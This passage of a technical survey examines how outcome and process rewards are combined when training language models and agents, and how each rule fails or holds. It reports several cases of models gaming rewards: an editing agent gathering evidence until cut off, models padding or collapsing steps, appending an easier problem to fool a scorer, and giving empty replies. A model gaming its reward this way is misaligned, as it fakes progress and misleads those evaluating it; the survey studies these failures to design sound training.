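An agent that works through dozens of actions can game a process score without writing a single false step. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, show this with Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained to edit film trailers. The agent looks at footage, runs editing tools and finally saves its work. There are four types of task:

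- Content Selection: choose the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: choose where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence of shots.

The outcome score rates the saved work from 0 to 1. For the first two types, a program compares the work with the real trailer. Rough Cut combines such a comparison with scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only that model's scores. For the process score, Gemini 3.8 Flash rates each turn −1, 0 or +1, and Zhao and colleagues average three such ratings.

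They trained with GRPO on eight attempts per task. For turn t of attempt i, the advantage was

A(i, t) = A_outcome(i) + λ · A_process(i, t).

Zhao and colleagues standardise the outcome and process parts separately, using GRPO's usual method. For the process part, they compare each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. With λ = 0.5, the combination resembles a weighted arithmetic mean that gives the outcome two thirds of the weight.

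Even at that weight, a highly rated turn can outweigh a below-average outcome. If an attempt's outcome is 0.3 standard deviations below average and the judge rates one of its turns 1.5 standard deviations above average, that turn's advantage is −0.3 + 0.75 = +0.45, so training reinforces the turn.

Zhao and colleagues ran 50 updates with the outcome score alone, with λ fixed at 0.5, and with a λ that fell to zero partway through. They tested each final model four times on 81 tasks from six films kept out of training.

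| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decaying λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off unfinished | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
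| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

With a fixed λ, the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The final model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often reached its limit (for example, 100 turns) before saving anything. It did worse than the untrained model on Content Selection.

This differs from the runaway sum in the first study because each turn is credited only with its own process score, so a longer attempt does not automatically earn more. The judge's instructions are a likelier explanation. Under them, a turn earns +1 for new task-relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that demonstrably makes progress. It earns 0 for routine file operations or for producing a valid file without other verified progress. Looking at more footage can therefore earn a point, while saving the finished list of shots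 earns none. Each extra look may have been reasonable by itself, but the process score did not account for the shrinking number of turns left. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the model overused habits that had helped it at first.

#### Reducing the process weight to zero

The remedy was to take the process score away before it did damage. Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then used

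λ = 0.5 · [1 − (u − 20) / 10]³

for update u, reaching 0 at update 30. The cube makes the fall steep at first. The weight is about 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25, so most of the process signal disappears within five updates.

Unfinished attempts fell from 44.1% to 6.2%. On the three shorter types of task, the average score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome alone. The two are roughly tied, because the gain came entirely from Narrative Sequencing and scores on the other two types were slightly lower.

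The process score seems to have helped on Fine Cut. Training on the outcome alone raised the untrained model's score by 0.050, while adding the process score raised it by 0.087 with a fixed λ and by 0.141 with a decaying λ. The decaying λ's final score of 0.293 is 45% above the outcome-only result. Fine Cut attempts are the longest, averaging 65 turns with outcome-only training, and they mix good and bad turns more than attempts at the other tasks do. In the untrained model's attempts, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad. An outcome score gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it doesn't separate the good turns from the bad ones.

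The size of this gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from one training run, and the four tests of each model measure only how much its attempts vary. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval from 20 to 30 after seeing where the fixed-λ run went wrong, and they started the decaying run from that run's model at update 20. A new task would need its own interval, and finding it might require letting a run fail first. On Fine Cut, both scores also come from Gemini models, so part of the improvement could reflect the two judges' shared preferences.

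### Whether the formula or the scorer failed

If the gaming would still raise the score when every step score was exactly right, the formula is at fault (the step aggregation, the merging rule or the baseline). This is true of needless correct steps, since a perfect scorer would still call them correct and a sum would still reward them. The "Happy Birthday" case depends on wrong step scores, because a scorer that recognised the phrase as the whole answer to a mathematics problem would give it nothing.

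Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw both kinds of failure while training a 7-billion-parameter model. One of their rewards was 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times an overall verdict, both from a process reward model (PRM) that writes out its reasoning. With this reward, the model learned to split simple arithmetic into tiny steps. One problem took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270.

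A model can still raise an average step score by splitting correct steps into smaller ones, although an average, unlike a sum, cannot grow without limit. With one wrong step, the share of correct steps is 0.947 in a 19-step solution and 0.974 in a 39-step solution. With a weight of 0.4, that difference adds only 0.011 to the reward. But if all the solutions in a group get the same outcome verdict, such differences alone determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

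Another of their formulas made each correct step worth 1 divided by the number of steps, then subtracted an average at every step. The model responded by putting its whole solution into one step, as in PURE's second kind of gaming. Again, the formula would have rewarded this even if every step score had been correct.

In their third case, the scorer failed. The model attempted the problem, then added a different problem that it could solve. The PRM based its score on the added problem and gave the response full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on two sets of benchmark problems fell to nearly zero. No merging rule could have detected the switch from those scores. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by checking the response itself, requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

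The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change one component at a time. When Cheng and colleagues kept their PRM but replaced the sum with the minimum, training collapsed at update 270 instead of update 25. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the opposite experiment, which used PURE's code and the minimum in every run and changed only the PRM. One PRM had learned from human step labels, while the other had the same base model and training solutions but learned from a language model's own judgements of where the first error was.

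With the human-labelled PRM, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 updates. With the other PRM, the same model completed all 532 updates with no sign of gaming, as did the smaller mathematics model. Qwen2.5-7B gamed both PRMs. It wrote almost nothing under the human-labelled one, often just a line break, for a score of about 0.65, while under the other it wrote one correct opening step and stopped, for scores as high as 0.99. Using the minimum delays gaming with some scorers, but does not prevent it when the scorer rewards blank responses.

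These runs also weaken the case for adding verified answers to a tenth of the problems. Doing so did not reliably delay the gaming, and in one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model the collapse came earlier. A rough calculation shows why a tenth may be too little. If an honest solution has a minimum step score of 0.5 and is right 70% of the time, and a right answer adds 1 on a tenth of the problems, honest solutions average 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.57. An empty reply that scores 0.65 still does better. The verifier would have to cover more than about 21% of the problems before honest solutions scored higher. That threshold depends on how much the scorer overrates empty replies, which is unknown before training starts.

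Both the judge and the merging rule contributed to the video-editing agent's failure. The judge may have been right about most individual turns, but it did not measure whether the agent was getting closer to delivering something. The merging rule then rewarded good turns even in attempts that delivered nothing. A gate on the outcome would have withheld the process reward from those attempts, even with the same judge. Reducing λ to zero stopped the judge and the rule from influencing training while the agent could still learn to finish its work, though it fixed neither of them.

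## Training methods that keep the outcome score in charge

Several newer training methods use a gate or similar control to prevent gaming like the video-editing agent's. They differ mainly in which solutions the process score can affect.

### Process scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores as the training signal only when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training follows ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, the group gives no signal, because the researchers regard such problems as solved.

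In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, as under the product. But a wrong answer gains nothing from high PRM scores for its steps.

If all four are wrong, VeriGate first gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the same answer:

c(i, j) = r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, Sᵢ),

where r(i, j) is the PRM's score for step j of answer i, and Sᵢ is the number of steps. GRPO's usual formula, applied to all the sums in the group, then gives each step's advantage. The idea is to credit early steps for the good steps that follow them.

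| Wrong answer | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good until the last step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +0.13, −0.41, −0.89 |
| Mistake at the second step | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.35, −0.83, −0.89 |
| Wrong from the start | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.71, −0.83, −0.89 |
| Restates the problem six times | six scores of 0.9 | 5.4, 4.5, 3.6, 2.7, 1.8, 0.9 | +2.29, +1.75, +1.21, +0.67, +0.13, −0.41 |

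Training would reinforce the restatements far more than the nearly right answer. With only two restatements, the padded answer's steps would get +1.80 and +0.35, the same as the first two steps of the nearly right answer. Gao and colleagues found this weakness in summed step scores, and the gate confines it to groups in which every answer is wrong.

The paper proves that adding the same amount to every sum in the group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't protect against every trick that inflates step scores. If a stock phrase adds 0.1 to every step score, the first sum of a six-step answer rises by 0.6 but the last by only 0.1, so the sums don't all shift equally and long answers gain. The proof also doesn't apply to a trick that only some of the answers use.

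Groups like this are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, the main training set. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the share was still 39.9%. On a harder set, it was 78.2% after training. The researchers' plots show that the PRM separates right from wrong solutions least well on hard problems, where VeriGate relies on it most.

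The published scores for the same model give these averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, outcome only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, outcome only | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, no gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, with the gate | 27.8% |

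The gate clearly matters more than how steps are credited. The headline gains, 20% for the small model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model, are averages of relative gains and amount to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. One of the relative gains in those averages, 50%, comes from a single extra correct answer on a 30-problem exam.

The process score can still be useful when every answer is wrong. The researchers trained the small model only on 2,969 problems that it had failed on every attempt. It then averaged 24.7% over the six benchmarks with VeriGate and 14.9% with ordinary GRPO. VeriGate also seems to cause less gaming than using the product as the reward. In a test where both trained models were right less than 2% of the time, the product-trained model scored 0.51 under the PRM used in its training but 0.03 under another PRM. The VeriGate model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Its steps therefore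 rated higher under the other PRM, but it found no more right answers.

Two other papers handle wrong answers differently. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres process scores among the wrong answers, so that they get no bonus on average for fluent reasoning, although the wrong answer with the highest process score still gets more reward than the others. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) lets an unfinished attempt keep the process rewards that an independent check has confirmed.

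### Process scores only among right answers

The opposite rule ignores the process score when the answer is wrong and uses it to rank the right answers. In *ReCode* (2025), a program earns a process reward only if it passes every test. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used a similar gated reward and varied the weight of the process score. Without the process score, training lowered accuracy on abductive tasks, which require finding an explanation for given facts. A weight of 0.2 was enough to restore accuracy. This process score measures how closely the steps match a known reference, so it is probably harder to game than a learned scorer.

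*Beyond Correctness* uses process scores to choose the training examples and only the outcome score as the reward. It keeps right answers with high average process scores and wrong answers with low ones. Models trained this way were more accurate than those trained with GRPO or with a weighted blend of the two scores, which led the model to write long, repetitive steps. However, the filter tends to discard wrong answers whose steps score well, so training does not push the model away from them. It also discards right answers with poor steps instead of penalizing them.

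#### Normalizing the two scores separately

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the right answers inside the advantage calculation. A language model judge reads a reference solution, then gives each solution a process score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The outcome part of the advantage is ordinary GRPO over the whole group. The process part applies the same formula to the process scores of the right answers alone, and is 0 for wrong answers or if there is only one right answer. The total advantage is the plain sum of the two parts.

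The next table compares this with GRPO on the product of the two scores.

| Answer | Process score | Advantage, product | Advantage, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Right, with gaps | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | – | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong | – | −0.90 | −1 |

Unlike PAPO, multiplying the two scores still reinforces correct answers with gaps in their reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% with the outcome score alone, 46.7% with the product and 51.3% with PAPO. Normalizing the process score separately but over all answers reached 49.6%, so most of the gain comes from normalizing separately. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO was ahead in 28 of 30 comparisons.

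PAPO's lead over the product must come from groups that mix right and wrong answers. When every answer is right, the product equals the process score, so the two methods give identical advantages. In mixed groups, as Tan and colleagues point out, the gap between right and wrong answers outweighs the process score under a single normalization. They also partly credit the result to PAPO keeping a signal when every answer is right, but that only distinguishes it from outcome-only training, which loses the signal.

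Several checks support PAPO. When random scores replaced the judge's, accuracy peaked at about 42% and fell to 37–39% by the end of training, compared with 49.7% for PAPO. When correct answers were rewarded for length, accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When the judge's score was the entire reward, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. On one hard problem, all three responses from that last model started properly, then switched to the same unrelated vector exercise and solved it neatly.

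The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct answers. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.87, much higher than the agreement on process in most earlier comparisons. But those answers came from the base model, which had not yet learned to write answers that the judge scores highly.

The normalization is another weakness. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, seven with a process score of 1 and one with 0.5. After normalization, the eighth answer gets −2.65, the same as if its process score were 0, so training penalizes a minor omission as heavily as a fatal flaw.

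Whether the outcome score always takes priority over the process score also depends on group size. In groups of eight, which Tan and colleagues used, a right answer can never score below a wrong one. In a group of 16 with 12 right answers, it can. If one right answer scores 0 on process and the other 11 score 1, that answer gets −2.74, while the wrong answers get −1.73. If the judge gave the 0 by mistake, training would push the model away from a sound solution harder than from the wrong ones.

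The main results measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the trained model's right answers rest on sound reasoning. One encouraging sign is that, among problems both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit check of the answer, compared with 22.7% for the model trained only on outcomes.

### The same idea applied to agents

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, also normalize the two scores separately, but they apply the process score to every attempt, including failures. A general-purpose model answers one yes-or-no question per step, whether the step made progress, and returns a probability p. The advantage of the step is

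A = A_outcome + w · (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps in the group. The floor of 0.1 stops the formula from inflating tiny differences.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Compared with GRPO on the outcome score alone, success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld rooms seen in training, from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. These gains are far larger than those reported for mathematics. The outcome score alone gives little training signal at first, since every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

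The formula closely resembles the one that led the video-editing agent to stop finishing its work. But it succeeded in ALFWorld, probably because the actions that complete a task also got above-average scores. The scorer also received instructions to reject repeated steps and pointless returns, along with the outcome of the attempt.

On WebShop, an early version failed much as the video agent had. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Within three updates, the number of attempts in which the agent bought something fell from 39 of 128 to 23. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, so that the process score can't favour browsing over buying in general. They also lowered w from 1 to 0.3, because at 1 the agent learned to buy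 late.

The choice of scorer mattered as much as the formula. When a simple rule gave a score of 1 to every valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying. After 60 updates, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% with the outcome score alone and 72.1% with the original scorer. Each figure comes from a single run.

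In Fan and colleagues' method, the process score can outweigh the outcome score. Suppose the process scores in a group have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With w = 1, a step that scores 0.9 gets +3.75 from the process part, which outweighs the −2.65 that GRPO gives the only failure in a group of eight. They acknowledge that their credit can change what the agent ends up learning to do.

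Researchers have also tried scaling methods other than separate normalization. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports that training stayed steady with its own method but could collapse with raw process rewards, rescaled process rewards, or a plain sum of process and outcome rewards.

### A reward with a guarantee

Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the main one so that a model learns faster. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two shaping methods so that the behaviours that are optimal under the outcome score alone remain the only optimal ones when process rewards are added.

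The simpler method subtracts a response's average step score from each of its step scores: F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄. The adjusted scores add up to 0, so the response's total reward equals its outcome score. The proof assumes a discount of 1, which means a reward counts equally whenever it comes.

Here are two ways to finish a solution that began with two good steps. Each good step scores 1, each bad step scores −1, and a right answer adds 1.

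| Ending | Step scores | Original total | Adjusted scores | Adjusted total | Adjusted total from step 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished steps, wrong answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor steps, right answer | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | −1 |

Under the original rewards, the wrong answer outscores the correct one 4 to 1. The adjustment corrects this when rewards are totalled over the whole response. However, PPO usually credits each step only with the rewards from that point on, and the polished wrong ending still scores higher at step 3. Ordinary GRPO uses the total for the whole response, so the process scores cancel out and training is the same as with the outcome alone. The method therefore helps only if training uses some form of step-by-step credit, but a guarantee about totals may not hold for that credit.

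The second method builds on action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes the process reward only where it would rank a wrong response above a right one. It lowers the process reward of a wrong response until its total is just below that of the best right one, and raises the process reward of a right response that would otherwise fall below a wrong one. This requires knowing the highest process reward available from each point in the solution, which in practice has to be taken from the responses already sampled.

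Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on a fixed set of about 84,000 responses with labelled steps. Under the original rewards, 3.2% of all responses were wrong yet had the highest total for their question. Either method reduced that share to zero. The three-page paper includes no proofs and trains no model, so it shows that the incentive disappears but not how training would go. In the results, every right response ties for first place, including those with poor steps, because both methods guarantee that the outcome alone decides what is optimal.

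A PRM can also be used safely as a baseline, an expected value subtracted from the outcome reward, but this may not improve results. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) first used a PRM's step scores as the reward. The model stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the outcome reward left it at 4.0%. Using the same PRM only as a baseline kept training stable, but the result was equivalent to using no PRM.

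### A better process score instead

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead removed the outcome score from the reward. They were concerned about right answers with bad reasoning, especially what they call miracle steps, where a solution jumps to the right result without deriving it. In one case, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

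Many of these jumps may come from memorized answers. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. An outcome reward reinforces a correct answer equally whether the model recalled it or derived it.

Their Rubric Reward Model works from a marking scheme for each problem:

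1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point scheme that should suit any valid method. It asks for specific things, such as stating that a divisor is not zero.
2. Gemini marks sample solutions under the scheme.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict those marks.
4. During training, the predicted mark divided by 10 is the whole reward.

They compared this with an otherwise identical run that rewarded only right answers. Their main measure, Verified Pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME with N = 1,024, Verified Pass@N rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Standard Pass@N, which checks only the answer, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%.

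This measures what a model can occasionally do. If just 2 of 2,048 attempts at a problem pass, a random half of the attempts will include at least one pass 75% of the time. With so many attempts, rare mistakes by the judge also matter. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people had labelled flawed. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would have an even chance of accepting at least one of about 23 flawed solutions that reach the right answer to a problem. These mistakes probably did not favour the new method, since eight of the nine came from the outcome-trained model. Gemini also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people found sound.

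Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, a drop of 71%. Missing preconditions, such as dividing by a quantity that could be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that do not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for small slips. In one example, the model derives the answer correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake while checking it.

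The overall improvement in soundness looks smaller in the human labels. People found flaws in 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The counts of each type of error leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks. Since training aims at full marks, part of the fall in these counts could come from flawed solutions getting full marks and so not being counted. The rubric-trained model still produced more right answers with sound reasoning in this sample, 304 against 251, and its remaining flaws seem less serious.

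Gaming remains a risk because nothing in the reward checks the answer separately. Mang and colleagues argue that their model did not learn to pad its solutions, because longer responses were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more failures, which could explain the correlation even if the model was padding. Their training also lasted only 200 updates. The judge-only run by Tan and colleagues improved until about update 300, then its responses grew longer and it collapsed, though the two set-ups differ too much to compare updates directly.

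### Polished wrong answers and flawed right ones

These methods handle the two ways in which outcome and process can disagree very differently.

| Method | Polished wrong answer | Right answer with flawed steps |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Discouraged in a mixed group, but possibly reinforced if every answer is wrong | Treated like any other right answer |
| PAPO | Discouraged in a mixed group, no effect if every answer is wrong | Ranked below sounder right answers, if the judge notices the flaw |
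| Step credit for agents (Fan and colleagues) | Highly rated steps can gain | Poorly rated steps can lose |
| Shaping by subtracting the average | Same total as any other wrong answer | Same total as any other right answer |
| Rubric reward | Reinforced if it fools the scorer | Lower reward, if the scorer notices the flaw |

A verifier can keep a polished wrong answer from outscoring a right one even when the process scorer is poor. But only the process score can detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. A method that uses the process score only on wrong answers, or guarantees that it never changes which behaviour is optimal, therefore does not correct that reasoning.

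The two approaches can work together. When Tan and colleagues gave PAPO a larger judge and a five-level scale, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 51.3% to 54.7%. An outcome gate would also block wrong answers that the Rubric Reward Model overrates. But 17.6% of the right answers that this model scored 10 out of 10 had flawed reasoning, and the gate would let all of them through.

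## How benchmark builders and developers combine scores in practice

Benchmark builders and AI companies mostly combine scores with simple formulas. They usually give a short reason for the type of rule and choose the weights by judgement. One exception is the exponent of 0.8 in *WorldReasonBench*, which Wu and colleagues tuned against a human ranking.

### Adding scores for physics experiments

Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMent*, test whether language models can find things out by experiment. A model gets a simulated scene, such as a block on a ramp, and 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time and taking readings. It must submit an answer within a fixed number of turns, between 5 and 20. Its score for a scene is

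100 × (0.40C + 0.15E + 0.15G + 0.10V + 0.10R + 0.10H),

where each part runs from 0 to 1:

- C is correctness, with part marks for questions that ask for several values.
- E is efficiency, the share of the allowed turns that the model leaves unused.
- G is groundedness, the share of numerical statements in its reasoning that match an earlier tool reading.
- V is the share of tool calls that run without an error.
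- R falls when the model keeps repeating the same pairs of words.
- H is accuracy on held-out categories of scene.

Chan and colleagues deliberately gave correctness the largest weight, but they report no comparison with other weights. They warn that the efficiency score can penalize a model for checking a correct answer. With 20 turns allowed, ten extra turns of checking lower the total by 7.5 points. A right answer adds 40 points through the correctness score, C, so the extra checking raises the expected total only if it increases the chance of being right by more than about 19 percentage points.

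Models can, however, earn points by rushing. One model had to measure friction by finding the angle at which a block starts to slide. It instead calculated an angle from the block's starting position and answered after two of its five turns. It failed the task but still earned 9 points for efficiency. Chan and colleagues publish efficiency separately because of this problem, but it still makes up 15% of the combined score.

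| Model | Accuracy, pass or fail | Correctness with part marks | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 0.583 | 0.537 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.5% | 0.555 | 0.420 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.5% | 0.480 | 0.418 | 55.4 |
| GLM-5 | 45.2% | 0.351 | 0.238 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 41.9% | 0.308 | 0.201 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.7% | 0.503 | 0.655 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.6% | 0.224 | 0.280 | 44.9 |

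Claude Opus 4.7 is sixth on accuracy but second on the combined score. Part marks alone would put it third. Efficiency then lifts it above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would be ahead of it by 61.3 to 59.1 if the formula left efficiency out and scaled up the other weights. The share of working tool calls doesn't affect the order, because every model scores at least 0.999 on it and gets the same ten points.

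The two measures of correctness also disagree. GLM-5 passes 45.2% of scenes but averages only 0.351 with part marks, even though part marks should never lower a score. Chan and colleagues explain that the model often gets a final value right but misses intermediate ones. Their pass-or-fail rule probably accepts such answers because it passes any answer contained in the expected one. If the expected answer is "4.0, 79.6, 6.0, 179.0", then "4.0" alone would pass but earn only a quarter of the part marks. Here the definition of the outcome score moves Claude Opus 4.7 further up the ranking than the process scores do.

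### Multiplying scores for business reports

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JADE*, multiply their two scores. They evaluate reports on business questions, such as which suppliers meet a buyer's requirements. These questions have no single right answer, so neither score is an outcome score in the strict sense. The evidence score is the average result of checking the report's factual claims on the web. The reasoning score comes from a weighted checklist, with negative weights for serious flaws. The combined score is

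S = max(reasoning, 0) × evidence.

The reasoning score has a floor of 0 because a negative score would reverse the effect of evidence. With a reasoning score of −0.2, good evidence (0.9) would give −0.18 and bad evidence (0.3) would give −0.06, so the report with worse evidence would score higher.

Lin and colleagues chose to multiply the scores so that a report would need both reliable evidence and strong reasoning to score well. The reasoning score also includes a gate that gives 0 to any conclusion that depends on a claim that failed the check. In one report, an agent had converted a price from Canadian to US dollars at the wrong rate, so its argument about pricing scored 0.

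A false claim therefore counts twice. If one of a report's ten claims is false, and one of its four equally weighted conclusions depends on that claim, the evidence score falls to 0.9 and the reasoning score to 0.75. Their product is about 0.68, almost a third lower than if every claim were true.

Across 18 combinations of models and tools, evidence scores averaged 84.0% and reasoning scores averaged 50.5%. Multiplying the two scores matters most in extreme cases. Lin and colleagues mention a market analysis that scored 100% for evidence and 5.3% for reasoning. Its combined score would be about 5% using the product and 53% using the arithmetic mean.

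The product and the average rank whole systems in nearly the same order. A ranking based on the average of the published evidence and reasoning scores correlates at about 0.97 with the published ranking. However, Google's Gemini Deep Research falls from first under the product to fourth under the average, where the top four systems are within one point of each other.

Lin and colleagues asked five experts to mark 180 reports. *JADE*'s scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.858 with the experts' marks, against 0.667 for a language model that gave a single overall mark. Most of the improvement came from checklists built on expert principles. Without web verification, the correlation was still 0.844, at less than half the cost per report. These results support the checklists but provide little evidence on whether multiplying scores is a good rule, because Lin and colleagues did not compare it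 with any other.

### What MiniMax and DeepSeek reward in training

The Chinese company MiniMax trains its agents on a sum. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the reward at each step is

r = α · process + β · speed + performance.

MiniMax's reward formula combines process, speed and performance. The process part penalizes mixed languages and badly formatted tool calls, and rewards well-structured reasoning steps. MiniMax says it added this part because one attempt can contain thousands of actions, and a reward for the outcome alone does little to show which of them helped. The speed part compares the time taken with a reference time, which encourages the agent to run tools in parallel. The performance part measures how well the agent does the task. MiniMax says α and β balance the parts, but gives no values or tests of them alongside the formula.

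Training credits each step with the sum of all later rewards, minus a baseline. Gao and colleagues saw a model pad its solutions under such a sum. An agent can't earn extra points by avoiding formatting errors more often, but it could earn them by adding well-structured steps. The speed reward discourages this padding, but the formula doesn't withhold it from failed attempts, so an agent that gives up early could also earn it. Rewarding how written reasoning looks can also make the reasoning a poorer guide to what a model does.

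MiniMax uses a gate when it selects training examples of app building. If an app doesn't install, start and load without errors, the company rejects the example. The checks on buttons, forms and appearance count only if the app passes. For office tasks that a program cannot check, the company compares candidates separately on the agent's actions and on the finished document.

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, left process scores out of the reasoning reward for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, describes the reward for the first version as a combination of two rule-based checks. One checks the answer by matching it or running code, and the other checks that the response follows the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs:

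- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the scorer complicates the whole system.

DeepSeek adds that models get better at exploiting a learned scorer as training continues. The experiments with summed scores and empty replies support this warning. But "inevitably" is too strong, because two of the three models trained with one PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* showed no sign of gaming it.

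DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in one language because this made the text easier to read, although it found that the reward slightly lowered performance. It added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety later in training, once the model could already reason well.

Ten months later, DeepSeek had to rely on a learned scorer, because a program that matches answers cannot check a written proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the model writes a proof and then assesses it, and a trained verifier marks the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

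R = format × (0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The format factor makes the total score zero if the format is invalid. The self-assessment score is higher when the model gives its own proof a mark close to the verifier's and describes the proof's faults accurately. The next table assumes a valid format and an accurate description of the faults.

| Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
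|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An honest assessment adds 0.24 whether the proof is good or bad, so the model has no reason to give up on a proof and admit failure. Overclaiming always lowers the reward. The weights seem to have been tuned, but DeepSeek does not report a comparison with other weights.

Both parts of the reward depend on the verifier, so a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly accepts can earn the full reward. DeepSeek runs a second check on whether the faults the verifier reports are real, and repeatedly retrains the verifier on proofs that are harder to judge. The second check mainly stops good proofs from losing marks for faults that don't exist, so catching convincing but flawed proofs depends on the retraining. The need to retrain a scorer had been one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding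 PRMs, but it accepted that need here. It avoided the problem of defining a step by having the verifier score the whole proof.

### Reporting two numbers instead of one

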